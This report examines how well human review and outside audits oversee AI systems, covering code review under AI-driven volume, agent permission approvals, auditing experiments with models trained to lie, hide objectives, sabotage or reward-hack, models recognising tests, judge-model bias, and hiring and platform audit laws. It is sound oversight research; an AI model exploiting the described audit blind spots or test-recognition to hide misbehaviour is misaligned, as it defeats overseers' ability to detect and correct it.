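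The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Not all of that increase came from AI. When He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, the gain associated with AI was about 1.46 times.

The company's total volume grew 3.1 times because the number of developers grew as well. The number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review spread from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests.

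Percentages understate the change because they apply to a much larger total. The table converts them into approximate counts for every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

| What people did with the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Merged or closed it with no human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
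| Total | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

Commented reviews grew about as fast as the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change. People seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of serious attention to give, and almost all of the extra volume was approved without comment or went through without a human reader. Some silent approvals may follow careful reading, and some changes need no comment, but this seems unlikely to explain why silent approvals nearly tripled.

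### What flat revert rates show

He and colleagues found no increase in developers undoing bad code after it was merged, which one might expect to see if review had become much worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. The merge rate drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

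That is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If a large share of the new code had broken the product within days, developers would have had to revert many more of every hundred changes.

A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides that undoing the change is better than patching it. Suppose 1 change in 100 contains a security hole that nobody will discover for a year. If reviewers used to catch half of these holes and now catch none, twice as many would get through per hundred changes, and about six times as many in total because volume has tripled, but the revert rate would stay the same. People who no longer read the code are also less likely to notice its faults.

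Even if quality did hold steady, the figures wouldn't show that the remaining human review was any good. The AI tools may have written cleaner code, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Perhaps human reviewers had never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, in which case reviewing less would have little effect on the revert rate. He and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and they say that their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code will be to maintain. Less reassuringly, they estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for pull requests in general. The data don't show whether those fixes were for old faults or new ones.

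This was also a single company, and an unusually keen one. Other evidence on workload is similar. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research finding that many AI-written pull requests get no review at all. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes needed no extra rounds but took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to merging. So the work per item may be growing along with the number of items, as in the earlier workload calculation.

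*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help them review thought it improved quality and speed, but in the survey they had no less difficulty keeping up than others did. That could mean the tools don't help much, or that the most overloaded teams are the first to adopt them.

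### Approval rates and moderators

The best published record of how people respond to an agent's requests comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and its August 2026 announcement gives a figure of 97 per cent. The two figures may not be comparable, so the rise could be due to differences in measurement.

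A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped paying attention. If 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of all requests. The figure is worrying because of the experiment in which most testers approved a command that they should have refused. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they do show that people read what is in front of them when they have one decision to make instead of a hundred small ones.

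By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some commands run without permission, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off entirely.

Social media and email companies have reviewed cases on a large scale for much longer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language, and how many decisions they reverse after complaints. The breakdown by language is useful because a Polish speaker usually can't clear a Latvian backlog, so cases in a small language queue up as they would for a lone specialist. But the number of moderators means little unless we also know how many cases each one reads and how long they spend on each.

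Reversal rates are a poor measure of accuracy because they depend on who appeals. Someone who loses an account by mistake has a reason to appeal. If a moderator wrongly dismisses a threat, the person in danger may never know there was a decision to appeal. A platform could have a low reversal rate because its moderators are good, or because its appeals process is slow and people give up.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, has described similar problems with account bans at Gmail. He told the Financial Times that the people overseeing the algorithm have many cases and a tight schedule, and may not be good at judging bans in the first place (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits what the experiments found.

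### Green's argument against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, for example in deciding who gets a benefit. Green argues that the evidence contradicts the policies' assumption that overseers can recognise and correct an algorithm's errors. He also argues that requiring oversight does harm, because it makes flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt and lets agencies and vendors blame the human who signed off when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to make that evidence public.

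The later studies support the first part of Green's argument quite well. Trained doctors followed planted errors, programmers were confident about code that was wrong, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. The software company's records also show how the second part could happen. Thousands of pull requests carry a human approval, and an outsider reading the log could not tell which ones anybody had read closely. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say the usual logs of agents' steps create "an illusion of accountability". But none of these studies tested whether an oversight requirement leads organisations to adopt worse systems, so that part of Green's argument rests on his reading of policy rather than on experiments.

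A natural reply is that most of this evidence concerns bad review, which better case selection, training and tools can improve. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that having a "human in the loop" is a matter of degree, and that designers should measure whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and whether the system recovers. If an agent does something irreversible before asking for approval, the person is only being notified.

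The best evidence that better tools help comes from another randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training judged six cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on three other AI models' ratings of the suggestion's accuracy. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

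That is a little over half of the 14 points that doctors lost to planted errors in the earlier trial. The comparison is loose because the trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. It may also overstate how well the traffic light works, because the researchers planted the errors and other models could probably spot many of them. Models trained on similar data may make the same natural mistake, and the light would then be green even though the answer was wrong.

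The evidence on training is weaker. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 per cent of silent faults in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions turned out. Every participant got this feedback, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice alone. Their confidence matched their results no better in the second round than in the first. The earlier experiment with covertly misbehaving agents supports selecting which cases to review.

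*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reading the output alone and need to supervise the agent while it works. This could well catch more errors, but it would also take much more of each reviewer's time, so an organisation could do this for only a small fraction of its cases.

Green and his critics can both be largely right, because their evidence comes from different conditions. People review poorly when they must approve every action. They do better when they have a few cases chosen for a reason, enough time, and a warning that something may be wrong. Green's objection still holds for rules that require human approval without limiting how much each person must approve, because such rules tend to leave people approving everything. It is also unclear how long the improvements last. The traffic-light trial covered six cases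 per doctor, and the software company's 28 months of records include no test of how many faults its reviewers could still catch.

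## Experiments on what auditors need and which audit work can be automated

People miss many faults when they review machine output in bulk, so hiring more reviewers is a costly way to add protection. Auditors might achieve more if they had better access to the model or left part of the work to AI. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on models in which they had planted a fault so that they would know what an auditor should find.

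### Trading access for data and computing power

Companies guard much of what auditors need to see, so *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests whether auditors can make up for a lack of access with more data or computing power.

They first chose something for an auditor to detect, such as a lie, and a measure of how well the auditor detects it. They used a probe in place of the auditor. The probe is a small neural network trained on examples with known answers and given only what an auditor could see.

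They then varied three resources: access, data and compute. Access is how much information about the model's inner workings the probe receives. At the lowest level it receives only the model's answer, and at the next it also receives the numerical scores behind that answer. Higher levels add the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and answer, starting with the layer nearest the answer. Data is the number of queries, and compute is the size of the probe. Goyal and colleagues trained and tested the probe 64 times for each combination.

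Finally, they drew curves joining the combinations that performed equally well. If a curve joins high access and little data to low access and plenty of data, the auditor can replace access with data. If it joins combinations that differ in only one resource, having more of that resource doesn't help the auditor.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most | Could data or compute replace access? |
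|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and compute | Largely |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Access | Not if the auditor saw only final answers |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | The hidden layer nearest the answer | Nearly, with 30 times as much data |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated how far a classifier's average prediction differed between two groups, as when a lending model favours men over women. This gap can range from 0 to 1. A bigger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, because anyone who can send enough queries can estimate each group's average prediction.

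In the manipulation task, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The score, here and for lies, is the chance that the probe rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only final answers scored about 0.5, however much data or compute it had. On average, access to the numerical scores behind the answers added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. With all of this information, the probe still averaged only about 0.7.

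To test lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used replies from language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, some of which had instructions to deceive. The probe scored an average of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Further layers added almost nothing. Scores differed widely between models. A probe that read only the text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, where extra data could make up for the missing layers. A regulator that based auditors' access requirements on Gemma would set them too low for Mistral's model.

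The probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance. More data usually made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, probably because the probes had fit the peculiarities of their training examples. An auditor looking for deception in a new model would also face unfamiliar lies, so 0.67 is the more realistic figure.

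A probe is also a poor substitute for an audit team. Somebody has to define its question in advance and supply labelled examples, which a real auditor would rarely have. People can choose what to ask next and notice things nobody told them to look for. Goyal and colleagues treat the probe's score as a lower bound, because another method might do better with the same resources. But their curves plot the best test result from the 64 runs, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best. They also didn't measure working time, so the curves don't show how many auditors better access would save.

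### The search for a hidden objective

In an earlier experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then asked human teams to find the goal. They called this an auditing game. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not.

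The result supports the case for deep access, but it doesn't show which part mattered. The training data may have been as useful as the weights, and Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to it. The teams' skill may have mattered too. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that auditors vary in skill, that recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is nearly impossible, and that anyone who repeats a game already knows the answer.

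AI auditors can repeat the game as often as researchers like. Anthropic built an agent that chats with the model under investigation, searches its training data and examines its inner workings. In the same game, the agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses, but when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The tools for searching the training data and examining the model's inner workings were essential to winning.

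Four independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would succeed about 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴) if somebody could always recognise the right answer. Running several copies of one agent therefore helps less than their number suggests, either because the copies make the same mistakes or because the combining step discards correct findings. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so both percentages may be too high for unfamiliar models.

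### What AI auditors find

A second agent in the same project wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified, and 88 per cent of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent looked for anything concerning and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many transcripts it produced.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool that grew out of this work. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a scenario. An auditor model then talks to the model under test, playing the user and simulating surroundings such as files and email. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user.

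Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions and five auditor models, which produced 7,770 transcripts. One person would need about a year to read them at ten minutes each. Anthropic also took about 15 minutes to recreate with Petri an evaluation that had first taken more than an afternoon to build. That comparison favours Petri because the researchers already knew what the evaluation should look like.

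The best evidence on how people and AI auditors work together comes from Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign ones. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to classify each model as a saboteur or benign, and he got all five right.

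Petri's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but the averages hid that evidence because even the benign models behaved oddly fairly often. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Reading all 2,100 at ten minutes each would have taken 350 hours, so in this case automation multiplied what one expert could do in an afternoon.

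The test was easy in some respects. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did, and Treutlein and colleagues say that Petri alone would have caught all three if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. The test also included only two benign models, far too few to estimate how often the method raises a false alarm.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *AuditBench*, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit to it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour in about 37 per cent of attempts. With the best tools, which used another model to generate a wide variety of prompts, it succeeded in just over half. The investigator easily found flattery, which appeared in nearly every reply, but often missed behaviours that appeared only in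 particular circumstances.

The investigator could submit up to ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success, so a successful attempt could include nine wrong guesses. That may be acceptable in research, but in a real audit somebody would have to investigate each guess before accusing a company of anything.

Tools that examine a model's internals did worse in AuditBench than varied prompting, which seems to conflict with the results of the auditing game. Tool quality may explain part of the difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better version of one such tool, which adjusts the model's internal calculations to make it more honest. On one family of AuditBench models, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 83 to 91 per cent of attempts with the new version, 35 to 39 per cent with the old one and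 42 to 44 per cent with neither, so the old version had apparently made the investigator less successful. These models were from the easier half of the benchmark, and the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that auditors can't judge the value of access to a model's internals from the first tools that use it.

### How much the set-up changes the score

Anthropic and its collaborators produced most of these results with their own tools. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), an outside group from Pivotal Research and three British universities, tested Petri in *Audit tools of the trade*. They varied the auditor model and the background material it received, then measured three behaviours in coding tasks. One was reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to pass an impossible task.

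The scores depended heavily on the set-up. When Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself, the average score for reward hacking was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 10. It was 1.3 when the auditor had a real codebase to draw on, and 9.1 when it had records of the model's behaviour on a related test. The model under test and the judges were the same each time. If a regulator required a score below 5, the model would pass two of these audits and fail the third badly.

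Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor received only a one-paragraph summary of the related test, without the records. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues used a different description of reward hacking. The results for the other two behaviours showed no consistent pattern.

Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores mean little and recommends comparing models instead, but comparisons can also change depending on what material the auditor is given. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 5.7 for sycophancy and Grok 4.5 scored 3.4. With the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0. With only 20 runs per score, the second difference could be due to chance, but anyone who had run only that version would have had no reason to think DeepSeek was more sycophantic.

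Human audits might vary as much as automated ones, but nobody has run the same human audit 20 times to find out. One advantage of automation is that it makes this variation measurable.

### Whether automation removes the staff limit

Automated auditing may be able to keep up with the number of models, because training a good human auditor takes years, whereas anyone with enough computing power can start a thousand copies of an AI auditor in an afternoon. Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, is already used outside the company. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and outside researchers used Petri in an independent evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

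The work that people still do limits how much time automation can save. If AI did 90 per cent of an audit instantly, the same staff could complete at most ten times as many audits, and if it did half, at most twice as many. Nobody has measured what share of a full audit AI can do.

Stein and colleagues estimate that an audit takes roughly 40 to 400 person-months per model. Petri mainly helps with one of the four kinds of test in that estimate, the one for behaviour such as deception. If it eliminated that work completely, an audit would still take 30 to 300 person-months. AI may well speed up the other three kinds too, but the experiments with auditing agents don't test that. They also don't test whether an AI auditor could establish that a company follows its own safety policy, or that the model under test is the one the company's customers use.

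The automated part of an audit also still needs people. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios, so researchers had to supply the ideas. Its automated judge sometimes missed subtle misbehaviour and flagged harmless behaviour, and Anthropic recommends that people read a representative sample of transcripts. The human work grows with the number of new risks and new kinds of model, but not necessarily with the number of transcripts. Automation probably raises capacity a great deal for routine checks of behaviour that somebody has already defined, but much less for discovering what to check.

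Outside auditors can also be limited by their dependence on AI companies for the models that do the auditing. Slater and colleagues stopped using Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge because it refused so often. OpenAI's safeguards also flagged many of their tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked them, so they had to leave that auditor out of one analysis. The safeguards exist for good reasons, as Slater and colleagues accept, but they can prevent an auditor with plenty of staff and computing power from running a test.

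### Tests that models recognise

As with sampling, running more automated audits doesn't help if the model recognises them as tests and behaves better than it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that, when asked, models could still reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use by the subject of the test, even after the institute had made the test surroundings realistic. This doesn't prove that models notice tests unprompted or change their behaviour, but it makes good results harder to trust.

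Researchers have responded by making the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that rejects implausible moves by the auditor, and the researchers rewrote their scenarios. Together, the changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3 per cent. The researchers focused mainly on awareness that models state in their reasoning, and had no firm evidence of the effect on unstated awareness. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a collaboration that included UK AISI and Anthropic, tripled the rate at which Petri's audits won comparisons for realism. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from a transcript of a real coding session, so the auditor has less to invent.

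Greater realism can make audit results harder to interpret. Petri 2.0 recorded fewer unrequested actions by several models, apparently because the models missed opportunities to misbehave that had become less obvious. Slater and colleagues also saw less reward hacking when the auditor had a real codebase. They suggest that the codebase may have made the auditor less inventive, or that models take fewer shortcuts in realistic work. The first explanation would mean that the realistic audit missed a fault, and the second that the artificial one exaggerated it, but the scores alone can't distinguish between them.

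### Who checks the checker

AI auditors may also share blind spots with the models they audit, especially when a company uses its own models for both. Some researchers even use one model for several roles. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge.

Anthropic reported slight evidence that AI judges can favour models from their own developer. When it compared five judges, GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower scores for misbehaviour than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. The two Claude judges agreed with each other more closely than any other pair, which could mean that they made the same mistakes or that both were right.

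A panel of judge models from different companies should reduce the bias. Slater and colleagues used one, as did Petri 2.0. Agreement among Slater and colleagues' three judges was moderate, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Slater and colleagues didn't compare the judges with people, so we don't know whether the panel was accurate. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so all the judges on a panel can make the same mistake.

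Planted faults are a more direct check because the researchers know the right answer, but they need to confirm that the fault is there. Sheshadri and colleagues' automated tests indicated that all 56 of their models showed the intended behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard, fixed in advance, to 13 AuditBench models. A model passed if it showed the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only 7 passed. The other six may show their behaviour more weakly, so an auditor who reports nothing unusual about one of them might be wrongly marked as failing, and some published success rates could be too low.

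They could also be too high as a guide to real audits, because faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own, though they may also be harder. When an auditor finds nothing in a new commercial model, there is no list of known faults to check that result against.

AI can also do part of the checking. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated search for errors in the tests that researchers use to evaluate AI agents. In one test where experts had already identified 24 problems, the AI auditors exactly matched 20 of them when scored by one judge model, and 19 and 17 when scored by two others. People then checked by hand every exact match behind the main result and found no false ones. This was a small job with only 24 problems, and it settled the question, which a fourth judge model could not have done.

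## What happened where laws called for outside audits

Experiments can show what an auditor can find, but not whether companies will hire one or how auditors behave when the company they audit pays them. New York City has required outside audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The EU requires outside audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first audit reports in late 2024. Neither law was written for frontier models, but there are records of what companies and auditors did under both.

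### Hiring tools in New York City

New York's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or ranks people for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit is a narrow statistical exercise. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest group's share. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so under this law alone, an employer could post a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

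Few employers posted audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), which searched until November 2024, found 116 audits from 31 organisations. The audits covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although nearly all of those companies use software to manage job applications.

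The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software even though only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. Of the 26 employers that answered when Wright and colleagues wrote to them, 23 said that it did not. The figures therefore don't show that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law.

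When an employer has no visible audit, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The employer may not use a hiring tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have had an audit and kept the result private, or posted it where no applicant would look. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate what share that is without knowing how many employers needed an audit.

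Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad audit private. The fine for not posting an audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. Auditors have told researchers that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected did. The tools in those reports may have been fair, or employers may have kept worse results private. Employers do publish some bad results. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled, 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

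### What the posted audits were worth

Many of the posted audits contain little information about the employer that posted them. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results show nothing about the tool.

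A more common problem is that 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants belonged to a single group, 70 per cent of the true ratios could be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If these applicants were distributed like the others, the figure would be 28 per cent. That still leaves a lot of doubt about audits that employers and vendors have sometimes presented as proof of fairness.

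The law allows most of these weaknesses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law does require audits to be repeated every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool.

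### When somebody checked the city

The New York State Comptroller audited how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law up to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

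The department had also looked at the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. These were unconfirmed, and the department says there is no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the difference is too large to attribute to differing judgment, especially as the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

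Those 32 companies had all published audits, so the city was checking employers that had at least tried to comply, not the far larger number that had posted nothing.

The department blamed limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and would gain from stricter enforcement. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to go looking for violations, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

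A shortage of auditors doesn't seem to have been the main limit on the number of audits. In Gerchick and colleagues' data on the law's first 16 months, three of the 11 auditing firms produced more than half of the reports. Some employers may have struggled to find an auditor, but most of those that replied to Wright and colleagues didn't think they needed one. As long as employers could decide that for themselves and nobody checked, training more auditors would have changed very little.

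### Large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act removes that discretion. The European Commission decides which platforms and search engines count as very large, and each of them must pay an independent auditor every year and publish the report. All 19 services in the first round did so. In the second round, 23 of 25 did, and KPMG had found no report from Temu or XNXX by December 2025.

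Three of the big accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, one of the most common auditors under the New York law, audited Wikipedia. Many of the accounting firms already did business with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

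These were large audits. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round. FTI Consulting's audit of X took a little over five months, from 17 March to 26 August 2024, according to its *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024). The large firms could take on such work at short notice because they already had the staff and a general method, ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard that grew out of financial auditing.

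Auditors under the Digital Services Act were paid by the platforms they audited, and they reached negative conclusions about nearly all of them. Every first-round report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In KPMG's second-round list, which counts Facebook and Instagram separately, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Stripchat received a fully positive one. These negative results don't necessarily mean that the auditors found serious problems, because a platform may have failed only a few of its many obligations. Holznagel (2025) read most of the first-round reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found that they revealed few substantive violations.

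### What the platform auditors left out

Articles 34 and 35 contain the obligations that most resemble a frontier developer's safety policy. They require platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, public health and other areas. Albert compared the auditors' conclusions on these articles across all 19 services and found that only X received a negative one. Auditors mostly checked that a platform had a documented process and a countermeasure for each risk it listed, and rarely asked whether it had listed the right risks.

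Some auditors gave no conclusion where the Commission was already investigating. EY left out 14 provisions from its audit of Facebook, and KPMG left out 6 from its audit of TikTok. The firms argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act, and Albert suspects that the firms fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them. Such a fear is understandable, but the omissions leave the audits without conclusions where violations are most likely.

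Auditors also let platforms define the standard. EY agreed with Meta that it would not offer legal interpretations, so it used Meta's definitions of terms in the Act such as "timely", which Meta in one case defined as 72 hours. An audit on that basis can establish whether Meta follows its own reading of the law, but not whether that reading is right. For example, the Act requires platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook's and Instagram's versions did not stay switched on, and EY did not treat this as a problem in its reports.

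The omission most relevant to AI concerns the algorithms that choose what people see. EY stated that it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. Zornetta (2026) examined the reports on all 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' disclosures.

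Solarova and colleagues give an example of what an auditor can miss by reading documents. Researchers set up TikTok accounts that never commented on anything, yet TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos it showed them with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only checked that the feature exists and produces explanations would miss that many of them are false, which a test account would reveal. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run such tests with simulated users, and automated auditing tools already do something similar with chatbots.

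X's auditor, FTI, showed that stricter work was possible under the same law. It gave its conclusions despite the Commission's investigation, and reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and moderation contribute to risk. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these risks, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree. For the next round, X hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the matters under investigation.

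X may have had other reasons for the change, and it may have been less compliant than other platforms to begin with. AliExpress was the only other platform of the 19 to switch, so we can't tell from two rounds of audits whether critical auditors generally lose clients. But the two rounds do show that a company can legally replace a critical auditor with one that has a known policy of saying less.

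### When the law waits for the inspectors

An employer in New York can still hire people without an audit. European product law is much stricter. The maker of a risky medical device can't sell it without a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state designates to assess products before sale. If there are too few notified bodies, either patients go without devices or regulators relax the rules.

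The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, increased demand for outside audits while reducing the supply. Notified bodies, the organizations that audit manufacturers and certify devices, had to qualify again under stricter rules before they could issue certificates. Manufacturers needed new certificates for products already on the market, and some kinds of product, including much medical software, needed a notified body for the first time.

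The old certificates were due to run out by May 2024. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided that manufacturers applied for a new certificate in time. The amending law, Regulation 2023/607, cites the notified bodies' insufficient capacity as one reason. It also notes that many manufacturers were not ready, so more inspectors alone would not have solved the problem. The postponement kept useful devices available but let devices approved under the weaker rules stay on sale for several more years.

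The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, largely avoids this bottleneck by requiring fewer outside assessments. Developers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including hiring, lending and welfare decisions. Systems that identify or categorise people by physical features need assessment by a notified body if the developer has not fully applied official technical standards. AI that forms part of an already regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure, so a diagnostic program may have to join the same queue as other medical devices.

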